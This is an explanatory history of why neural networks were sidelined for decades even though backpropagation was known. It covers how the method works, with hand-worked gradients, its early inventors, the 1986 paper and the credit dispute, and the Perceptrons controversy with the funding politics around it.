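# Why neural networks were dismissed for decades although backpropagation was known

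## Neural networks, backpropagation and the years in question

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until their outputs come close to the desired ones. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use them, and engineers train these systems with backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how each of those numbers affects the error. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, dates the development of backpropagation to the 1960s and 1970s and its first application to neural networks to 1981. It became famous in 1986. Yet for most of the half century before 2012, the leading AI researchers worked mainly on other approaches. They turned away from neural networks in the 1960s and again from the mid-1990s, for different reasons each time.

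### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. It consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units in the layer below, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A weight is the adjustable strength of one connection between two units. (Most units also add an adjustable constant, the bias, which works like one more weight.)

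The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers in between are hidden layers, and the depth of a network is the number of its hidden layers. Even a shallow network has many weights. A network that classifies handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one hidden layer of 800 units and one output for each digit, has 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 weights.

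Without a nonlinear activation function, a network with hidden layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The early networks of the 1950s and 1960s mostly used a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum exceeds some level and 0 otherwise. Later researchers preferred the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve with outputs between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1/4, or the similar tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. By 2015 the most popular choice was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), whose slope is 1 for every positive input.

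A network with no hidden layer can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), leading figures in the field's revival, illustrate this limit with the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different positions may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may have nearly the same pixels. No weighted sum of pixels can group the first pair and separate the second. Engineers used to get round this by designing features by hand, but hidden layers can learn the features from the data.

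### Error, gradient and gradient descent

Training starts from random weights, and choosing them is called initialisation. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the target, the answer a person has supplied. A common measure of the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats with new examples. In practice, most people use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a few examples. The gradient is then a noisy estimate, but each step takes little computation.

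Gradient descent is like walking downhill through a landscape where position represents the network's weights and height represents its error. The walk may end in a local minimum, a hollow that no small step leads out of, even though lower ground exists elsewhere. This cannot happen in a convex problem, where every local minimum is also a global one. Training a network with hidden layers is not a convex problem, which was a major concern for researchers in the 1990s. A network can also overfit, matching its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, so researchers judge it on a separate test set.

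### A gradient by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights. Let the input x and both weights be 1. The hidden unit is a sigmoid, and the output is a weighted value with no activation function. The target is 0, so the error is half the squared output. The first four rows below run forward from input to error. The others run backward using the chain rule of calculus, which gives the effect of a change through a chain of steps by multiplying the effects at each step.

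| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the hidden unit | w₁ × x = 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Output of the hidden unit, h | σ(1) | 0.731 |
| Output of the network, y | w₂ × h = 1 × 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Error | ½ × 0.731² | 0.267 |
| Change of error with y | y − 0 | 0.731 |
| Gradient for the output weight w₂ | 0.731 × h | 0.534 |
| Change of error with h | 0.731 × w₂ | 0.731 |
| Slope of the sigmoid at 1 | 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) | 0.197 |
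| Gradient for the earlier weight w₁ | 0.731 × 0.197 × x | 0.144 |

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should go down. If each moves by half its gradient, w₂ falls to 0.733 and w₁ to 0.928, and the error drops from 0.267 to 0.138.

The earlier weight moved about a quarter as far as the later one because its gradient was about 0.14, against 0.53. Backpropagation had multiplied the earlier weight's gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than 1/4. The effect is mild with one hidden layer, but in a deeper sigmoid network each further layer multiplies the gradient by another such factor.

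### Why backpropagation is cheap

Someone who didn't know the chain rule could find the same numbers by experiment. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.01 and running the network again increases the error by about 0.00144, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 0.144, as before. This method works for any network and takes a few lines of code, but it needs one run of the network, or forward pass, for every weight, plus one for the baseline. The digit reader above would need 635,201 forward passes for each example.

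Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, however many weights there are. It saves work by reusing results. For each hidden unit, the backward pass computes a single number, the rate at which the error changes with the input to that unit, and uses it for all 784 weights that lead into the unit. It computes the numbers for each layer directly from those for the layer above. If the digit reader had two hidden layers of 800 units, a single weight at the bottom would affect each output along 800 paths, and a third such layer would raise that to 640,000. Backpropagation doesn't trace each path separately, so an extra layer adds only that layer's arithmetic.

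The backward pass multiplies by the same weights as the forward pass, in the opposite direction, so the two take about the same amount of computation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the total at typically two to three times the computation of running the function alone, with a guaranteed maximum of six. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as the usual figure. Neither figure grows with the number of weights, so the difference hardly matters. If a forward pass took a thousandth of a second and backpropagation took three times as long, one sweep through 60,000 training digits would take about three minutes with backpropagation and well over a year with the weight-by-weight experiment.

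Backpropagation needs extra memory because the computer has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. It also requires activation functions with a nonzero slope over at least part of their range. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the gradient for every weight before it is zero. Backpropagation could not have trained the threshold networks of the 1960s without a change of activation function.

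Backpropagation is easy to confuse with gradient descent, but it only computes the gradient, which it does exactly, up to rounding. Gradient descent then uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights. Most of the complaints of the 1990s were about whether gradient descent would reach a good solution and how long it would take.

### The two declines

Experiments with networks that had a single layer of adjustable weights began in the late 1950s, and enthusiasm was high around 1960. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, interest cooled when researchers realised how little such networks could express, and nobody in the field had an efficient way to train deeper ones. By the late 1960s most researchers had abandoned the approach. Geoffrey Hinton, who began his career in the 1970s and wanted to study neural networks, worked at four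 research institutions between 1976 and 1986.

The boom began in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Researchers could now train hidden layers, and neural networks were popular for some years.

People who lived through the second decline date it differently. Hinton, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), dated it to the early 1990s and recalled that the machine-learning community "really lost interest in backpropagation". But Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), recalled that neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s and fell out of favour in the five years before they wrote. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton date the decline to the late 1990s. Simard and his co-authors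 wrote closest to the events, though they were discussing document-reading research. Interest probably declined over several years and at different speeds in different fields, and the mid-1990s is a fair date for the start.

The period also ended gradually. Around 2006, a group of researchers supported by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research revived interest in deep networks through pretraining, in which a network is trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data before ordinary training begins. As late as autumn 2008, a Princeton graduate student who later wrote the Understanding AI article came away from a course on artificial intelligence with the impression that neural networks were "a backwater". In 2009 a deep network set a record on a standard speech-recognition test, and neural networks began to win pattern-recognition competitions. Most other researchers changed their minds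 in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### What "dismissed" means

Most leading researchers in AI and machine learning turned to other subjects, and students, funding and conference places followed, although nobody had proved neural networks useless. The best-documented sign of this is that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. Simard and colleagues, who report this, add that the correlation was positive for "support vector machines", a rival kind of classifier. The negative correlation could reflect prejudice among the referees, a fall in the quality of the papers as strong researchers moved on, or both. Either way, young researchers had good reason to choose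 another subject.

During the first decline in neural network research, according to Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, a few people "persisted quietly", among them Stephen Grossberg, who by the 1970s had an algorithm that learned new categories without losing the old ones. During the second, psychologists stayed interested in backpropagation as a way to model how a mind might form representations, even after the machine-learning community had lost interest.

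Neural networks were also used in commercial products. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so have far fewer to learn. Banks began using these networks to read cheques in the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. In 2003 a convolutional network built by Simard's team had an error rate of 0.4 per cent on the standard test of handwritten digits, against 0.6 per cent for the best support vector machine in their comparison.

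That gap is about twenty images in a test set of 10,000, which helps to explain why it persuaded few people. The successes were also mostly on small images. When LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex pictures, the results were poor, so a sceptic in 2000 could reasonably conclude that the method suited little besides digits.

### The explanations on offer

The main alternative to a purely technical explanation of the first decline is that neural networks lost funders and students to symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. On this account, advocates of symbolic AI won that support with the help of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), which criticized neural networks.

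The explanations for the second decline are mainly technical. One is that gradients vanished or exploded, shrinking or growing exponentially as they passed back through many layers or time steps, so deep networks trained very slowly or not at all. A related one is that added hidden layers seemed pointless. Hinton wrote in his 2015 lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* that backpropagation did not seem able to make good use of them except in convolutional networks and a few similar designs. Another is that other methods were better, or at least safer, because support vector machines had a developed statistical theory and a convex training problem, while many researchers expected gradient descent on a neural network to get stuck in a poor local minimum. The last is that computers and datasets were too small. Sara Hooker makes this case in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020),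 arguing that most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before suitable hardware.

Hinton combines several of these explanations in his slides. Discussing backpropagation as it stood in 1986, he wrote, "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed", and gave four real reasons. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen their starting weights badly and used the wrong activation function. Fixing the first two problems took money and time, but the other two could in principle have been fixed on the computers of the day.

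## Who knew backpropagation before 1986

Researchers in several fields worked out backpropagation, or something very close to it, between 1960 and 1985. Most did not know of the others' work, and few were interested in neural networks. The builders of learning machines in the 1960s, who needed the method most, did not have it.

### Control theory

The earliest versions of backpropagation come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering aircraft, rockets and other systems. An engineer can divide a flight into many short steps and choose a thrust and direction for each. Every choice changes the craft's position and speed, which affect all the later steps and how far the craft ends up from its destination. To improve the plan, the engineer needs to know how a slight change in each choice would affect that final distance. This is the same problem as finding the gradient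 of a neural network, with steps in place of layers, choices in place of weights and the distance in place of the error.

Henry Kelley published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published a related one in 1961. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, describes both as applying the chain rule repeatedly through the stages of a system. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962, using only the chain rule. These methods already reused results from one stage to the next, which is why backpropagation needs little computation. They didn't explicitly handle connections that skip a stage, or save computation where connections are missing, though Schmidhuber allows that such extensions may have seemed obvious at the time.

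Control engineers read this work, and Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho included a similar algorithm in a 1969 textbook. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved. It quotes LeCun, who wrote in 1988 that the algorithms in the control literature resembled backpropagation so closely that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with discovering it. But as Olazaran points out, the resemblance matters to the history of neural networks only if somebody in that field used it.

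### Failed attempts to train hidden layers

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt led the best-known neural-network project of the period. His machine, the perceptron, passed an image through a layer of threshold units with fixed connections and adjusted only the weights leading to the output. He proved that his learning rule would find suitable weights for this last layer if any existed.

Often no weights in a single-layer network gave the right outputs. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single layer can't do this, because if each input alone is enough to exceed the threshold, both together exceed it too. Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. Both inputs feed the output unit with weights of 1, and that unit has a threshold of 0.5. The inputs also feed the hidden unit with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold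 of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Sum at the hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that several layers could compute any logical function. But a person had to choose the weights, and Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the hidden layers. Training them was difficult because the training examples include a target for each output unit but none for the hidden units.

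Rosenblatt's 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, describes a "back-propagating" procedure for correcting errors. It used rules of thumb to turn the errors at the outputs into artificial errors for the hidden units. It did not calculate a gradient, and learning became unstable unless the hidden layer changed much more slowly than the output layer. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) calls modern backpropagation "quite different".

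Olazaran reproduces part of a list of fifteen unsolved problems from Rosenblatt's book. One was to find an efficient way of training the earlier connections, which Rosenblatt counted among the "mopping-up" tasks. He was more worried about getting a perceptron to separate a figure from its background, or to recognise relations such as one object being inside another.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked on a similar machine, the Madaline. When it gave a wrong answer, they changed the first-layer units that needed the smallest adjustments to correct it, and they adjusted the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes worked. Widrow reported some successes in 1962 with three units in the first layer and one in the second. With larger networks, the group learned to train the first layer when the second was fixed, but never both together. "I couldn't imagine anything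 to do it, any way to do it," Widrow told Olazaran. By the mid-1960s he was having more success applying single-layer methods to radio antennas, and he stopped working on neural networks. The learning rule he had devised with Marcian Hoff was later used in telephone modems and echo cancellers.

Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson had the same problem at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Their machine, Minos, produced its output by a majority vote among its first-layer units, and they wanted to give the votes adjustable weights. Nilsson wrote in 1965 that there was no efficient procedure for training both layers at once. Rosen recalled that his group never solved this problem and that "everybody was aware" of it. By 1966 they had turned to symbolic AI and were starting work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

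Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, when backpropagation was famous, so people may have remembered the missing algorithm as more important than it had seemed at the time. The groups also had other reasons to stop, including a shortage of money at SRI. But Hawkins and Nilsson had written about the lack of such an algorithm in the 1960s, so they certainly saw it as a problem then.

A few people elsewhere trained hidden layers. Schmidhuber points to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Soviet Ukraine, who from 1965 built deep networks one layer at a time, fitting each layer by regression and removing units that did not improve results on separate data. In 1967, Shun-ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all layers together by stochastic gradient descent. He and a student trained a network with two adjustable layers to separate classes that no flat boundary could divide. Schmidhuber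 considers backpropagation generally more efficient than Amari's approach, but Amari had the main idea that the American groups were missing.

### Why threshold units hid the solution

Suppose the exclusive-or network starts with weights of 0.5 from each input to the hidden unit, and all its other weights are right. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit receives a sum of 1, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it stays off and the network wrongly outputs 1. Raising one of the two weights to 0.51 brings the sum closer to the threshold, but the hidden unit stays off and the error is the same. The error doesn't change until that weight passes 1, so gradient descent has no direction to move in.

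Replacing both threshold units with sigmoids, and subtracting each unit's old threshold from its sum, gives an output of 0.6781 when both inputs are 1. Raising the same weight to 0.51 lowers the output to 0.6770, which is closer to the target of 0. Gradient descent can use even this small improvement.

Thresholds had not caused this problem in single-layer networks, because Widrow and Hoff's rule compared the target with the weighted sum before thresholding, and that sum varies smoothly with the weights. This method fails for a hidden unit, which has no target of its own and passes on only a 0 or 1.

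Researchers used thresholds partly because they were imitating the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of the nerve cell in which the cell either fires or doesn't, and it became the standard. Thresholds can't fully explain why researchers didn't use gradient descent, though, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book also covered units with continuous outputs and he didn't train those by gradient descent either.

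### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, gave the first general description of backpropagation in a master's thesis about rounding errors. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation in a long calculation introduces a tiny error. To estimate how much these errors affected the final result, Linnainmaa needed the rate at which the result changes with each intermediate value. He found that one backward sweep through the calculation gives all of these rates. The method worked for any sequence of basic operations, so it covered networks with any pattern of connections, but the thesis did not mention neural networks.

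Few people noticed Linnainmaa's work on the reverse mode of differentiation, the method behind backpropagation. According to *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012), he published some of his results in English only in 1976 and did not present them as an efficient way to compute gradients. He got little response until the mathematician Andreas Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank had reinvented the method himself in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed in about as many operations as the function itself. Griewank also lists several other inventors, among them a chemical engineer who used the idea about five years before Linnainmaa.

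The method was not common knowledge even among specialists in optimisation, who had much to gain from it. Philip Wolfe, a leading figure in the field, complained in 1982 of "a common misconception" that computing a function of n variables and its gradient took about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. He wrote that the usual ratio was 1.5.

### Werbos and his thesis committee

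Paul Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, was the first to connect the efficient method to neural networks. In 1970 or 1971 he took the idea to Marvin Minsky at MIT. Werbos argued that real nerve cells vary their firing continuously, so a model could use smooth units and calculate derivatives through them. By Werbos's account, Minsky was not interested and replied that every neural modeller knew nerve cells followed the McCulloch and Pitts model.

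In 1972 Werbos wrote a paper of about twenty pages on training a multilayer perceptron. A Harvard scientist told him it was clear and would work but was too slight for a doctorate. Werbos later said the doubters at Harvard included Ho, whose textbook with Bryson contained a similar control algorithm. The political scientist Karl Deutsch helped by suggesting a political forecasting problem. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method, which he called dynamic feedback, to predicting nationalism, and discussed neural networks only briefly. In 1975 he lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher, who later admitted it had soon disappeared under other papers.

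Werbos tried again around 1981, while working at MIT. He proposed a neural-network project to the mathematician Charles Smith, who turned him down. According to Werbos, this was because he was a civil servant and not the right person for it. Werbos presented a paper at a conference in New York the same year, and it was published in 1982. Schmidhuber regards it as the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks.

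Most of this story comes from Werbos, who told it years later and had a grievance. But Minsky confirmed part of it in his own interview with Olazaran. He brought up a man who had once had the idea of backpropagation, and recognised Werbos's name when Olazaran mentioned it. Minsky still thought backpropagation was "not a good discovery", because in his view it needed about 100,000 repetitions, could not learn anything difficult and would usually get stuck in a local minimum.

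### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton told a University of Edinburgh interviewer in 2024 that Rosenblatt's book was one of the first things he read as a graduate student there in 1972. In an early project he specified by hand what every group of units should do at each moment, because "we didn't know how to train hidden units then". In 1985 he, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski published a method for training hidden units, the Boltzmann machine.

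Each unit of a Boltzmann machine is either on (1) or off (0), and it switches on at random with a probability given by the sigmoid. A small change in a weight changes this probability slightly, so training can follow a gradient even though the outputs are binary. Connections work in both directions. During training, the program first holds the input and output units at the values in an example, lets the hidden units settle, and counts how often each connected pair of units is on together. It then releases the input and output units and counts again. The weight between two units goes up if they were on together more often with the examples in place, and down if less often, so the hidden units need no targets.

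The method's weakness is that it relies on the difference between two noisy counts. Suppose a pair of units is on together 52 per cent of the time with the examples in place and 50 per cent without. If the program samples 100 independent states in each phase, the typical error in the difference is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the real difference of 2. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 5,000 states in each phase, and the network also needs time to settle. Sejnowski found backpropagation about ten times faster when he tried it. Hinton, in the Edinburgh interview, called the Boltzmann machine "a great idea that never worked that well". Olazaran nevertheless credits it with encouraging others to look for ways to train different kinds of multilayer network.

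### Parker, LeCun and the 1986 paper

David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France both published methods for training multilayer networks in 1985. Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had reached a similar method around 1982, and he told Olazaran that he learned of their work only later. He and Hinton did not pursue his method at first, partly because Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine. They returned to it in the mid-1980s and published it with Williams in 1986, in *Nature* and as a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural-network models of the mind.

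Rumelhart and his colleagues derived their method by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the unit's error (the target minus the output) multiplied by the input on that connection. A hidden unit has no target, so they replaced its error with a number that the backward pass computes from the layer above and that includes the slope of the unit's sigmoid. They considered the sigmoid's shape an advantage because its slope is steepest when the output is 0.5, so learning makes the largest changes to units that are not yet clearly on or off.

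The paper's experiments were small, but they showed that hidden units could learn something useful. In one, a network with three hidden layers learned the relationships within two family trees, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit came to represent a person's generation, which was not given in the input, and another came to represent the branch of the family. The results interested psychologists as well as engineers, and backpropagation soon became the most widely used method in the field. Cheaper computing also helped, since by Schmidhuber's estimate its price had fallen about a thousandfold since 1970.

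### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the wrong people get credit for backpropagation. He says that Linnainmaa published the algorithm in 1970, Werbos applied it to neural networks, and several people who republished it in the 1980s failed to cite them, even in later surveys. He answers the objection that backpropagation is only the chain rule, which Leibniz knew in 1676, by saying that it applies the rule efficiently to large networks, whereas many other ways of applying it are inefficient.

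The argument resurfaced in 2020 over the Honda Prize, which Hinton had won the year before. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique accusing the organisers of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and Rumelhart had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this demonstration had made it popular.

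The two men therefore agree on the main facts. Schmidhuber still disputes the novelty of the demonstration, since Amari's network had learned internal representations almost two decades earlier. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his own team's work features prominently in his histories, but his dates for Linnainmaa and Werbos are correct. Although LeCun had his own version of backpropagation to defend, he wrote in 1988 that the importance of the 1986 paper should not be overlooked: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

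Werbos went further than Schmidhuber and suggested to Olazaran that his idea had reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. Smith, who had turned down Werbos's proposal, later helped to fund the group. Rumelhart firmly denied the suggestion and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after the group published. Olazaran leaves it as an allegation, and only Werbos's own account supports it in the interviews.

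### Which decline came "despite" backpropagation

Widrow's group and the SRI group gave up on neural networks in the mid-1960s, years before Linnainmaa's thesis, when mainly control engineers had a method like backpropagation. The decline of the 1960s was therefore not a dismissal of backpropagation. Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, suggested in 1988 that the famous demonstrations were so small that they "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He told Olazaran that this would have made no difference, because everybody already knew about hill-climbing, the general idea behind gradient descent, and nobody was paying attention. He is probably right that the computers of 1970 were powerful enough. But Widrow and Nilsson had been paying attention, and they still had not found a way to apply hill-climbing to hidden layers.

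Backpropagation was in print during the 1970s, but hardly anyone who worked on neural networks had read about it. The method was mostly overlooked in those years, though Minsky and the Harvard committee heard the idea from Werbos and rejected it. After 1986 it was common knowledge in the field. Researchers had been using it for almost a decade when interest in neural networks fell again in the mid-1990s, so only that second decline happened even though the field knew about backpropagation.

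## The case that neural networks lost a contest for support

Research needs money, computers and students, and a field that loses them can shrink even if its ideas are sound. According to the sociological account, this happened to neural networks in the 1960s, when advocates of symbolic AI won the support that both sides wanted. Olazaran makes the most detailed case for this account. There is much less evidence for a similar contest in the 1990s.

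### How a scientific dispute ends

Olazaran drew on a school of sociology that studies how scientists settle disputes. Harry Collins, a leading member, argued that people can always interpret a result in more than one way, because they can question the assumptions behind it. Most disputes do end, however, and on this view they end when one side has so many allies, including funders, colleagues and even machines, that the other can no longer get a hearing. The outcome is then hard to reverse, because students learn the winners' methods and new work builds on them.

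Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines the usual story that Minsky and Papert's proofs forced researchers to abandon neural networks. Olazaran argues that people came to accept this story because symbolic AI had gained legitimacy, authority and control over resources in the field.

Symbolic AI took shape between about 1955 and 1965 around Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who worked at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, at Stanford and at MIT. Its early programs played chess and proved theorems. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, saying the approach's progress was "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the lack of any rival theory as evidence for their own. Olazaran points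 out that the earlier dispute had helped cause that lack.

The dispute was partly personal. Minsky and Frank Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences drew an audience. Publicity made it worse. In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded the perceptron, presented it to the press, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The demonstration was a computer simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and it got 97 out of 100 correct.

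Overselling can't be the whole reason neural networks lost their backing while symbolic AI kept its own. Critics later blamed Rosenblatt's exaggerated claims for the collapse of neural network research, but symbolic AI had the same kind of publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained about the article, but Charles Rosen, whose robot Shakey was its main subject, remembered the attention as useful.

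### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert began their study of perceptrons around 1963. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind it, and that they had thought neural networks were diverting money and effort from better research.

Minsky and Papert analysed machines like Rosenblatt's, in which only the weights leading to the output could be adjusted. Threshold units, which they called association units, had fixed connections to the input grid. They assumed that each association unit was connected to only a small part of the grid, since otherwise a single unit could do the whole job. They called the largest number of points connected to any one unit the order of the perceptron. Rosenblatt's first machine had 400 input points and allowed at most 40 connections to each association unit.

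One of Minsky and Papert's test problems was parity, in which the output should be 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, this is exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every input.

The case of three inputs shows why. Suppose each unit is connected to at most two of them and some set of weights computes parity. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so the machine would still work if the inputs were rearranged. The six possible arrangements give six working machines. For every pattern, the average of their weighted sums must also be on the correct side of the threshold, and this average depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on. Since each unit combines at most two inputs, the average has the form a + bm + cm². For parity, it must be at or below the threshold when m is 0, above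 it at 1, at or below it at 2 and above it at 3, which takes three crossings. A quadratic curve can cross a given level only twice, so no such weights exist. With 400 inputs, the average would have to cross the threshold 400 times, which requires a unit connected to all 400.

The other famous problem was connectedness, or whether all the marks in a picture form a single figure. For this problem too, Minsky and Papert considered units that each take input from only a small circle of the picture. A picture might have three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. This table gives example sums, with a threshold of 0.

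| Left link joins middle to | Right link joins middle to | Connected? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | no | −1 |
| bottom | top | yes | +1 |
| top | bottom | yes | +1 |
| bottom | bottom | no | +3 |

Moving the left link alone has to raise the sum above the threshold, and so does moving the right link alone. No unit receives input from both ends, so moving both links adds the two increases. The machine therefore classifies the last figure as connected, although the top bar is now detached. Other weights would change the numbers but not the result.

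Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could easily solve both problems and needed very little memory to test connectedness. Olazaran considers this comparison one of their most effective moves because it contrasted the weaknesses of perceptrons with the strengths of the digital computer, the main tool of symbolic AI.

### What it only conjectured

Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. They saw no reason to think that the attractive features of the single-layer machine would carry over to such networks, and stated their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem.

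Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had used it this way, and said more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do. Minsky had sounded less regretful in 1981, when he told the *New Yorker* writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those".

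David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, interpreted the same theorems differently in a 1970 review. He wrote that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or easily tell whether a complicated tangle is connected. A model of human perception could therefore fail at both tasks and still be good. He also said that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the simple perceptron as a first step, and that the abilities of more complex ones were "still mostly unexplored". Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that the book's results were good mathematics but irrelevant to his group, which had already been working on more complicated networks.

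Block accepted Minsky and Papert's theorems but disputed their conclusions, and he was right that the theorems implied nothing about multilayer networks. Neither side, however, had a method for training such networks, and American groups had been failing to train hidden layers for about ten years. Anyone deciding what to fund or study in 1969 had to choose between Block's hope and Minsky and Papert's guess. Their pessimism turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable at the time.

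### Who had the money

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. It concentrated this money on a few centres, which used it to buy computers that other groups couldn't afford. The neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964.

Rosenblatt's main backer was the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, recalled about twenty years later that ONR had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years before. That may have included money for his other projects, such as experiments on transferring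 memories between rats.

The two men also explained the lack of money differently. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared, because he was not offering large practical benefits. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought building a larger machine would have been pointless. Both officials were defending their own decisions, but Yovits had supported the project and had little reason to disparage it. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been in a peace movement during the Korean War.

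The best evidence that the choice of approach affected funding comes from SRI. After Rosen's group gave up neural networks, it proposed a mobile robot based on symbolic AI, and much the same team eventually got large grants from ARPA. Rosen said it took a year and a half to two years to persuade the agency, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

### The groups that had already stopped

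*Perceptrons* can't have caused the main American groups to give up, because Widrow's group and SRI had stopped working on neural networks by 1965 or 1966, after failing to train hidden layers. Olazaran accepts this and treats the book as the final push, but he says Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s. Minsky criticised perceptrons in a widely read 1961 review and occasionally consulted for SRI. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". In the mid-1960s SRI hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach the group LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

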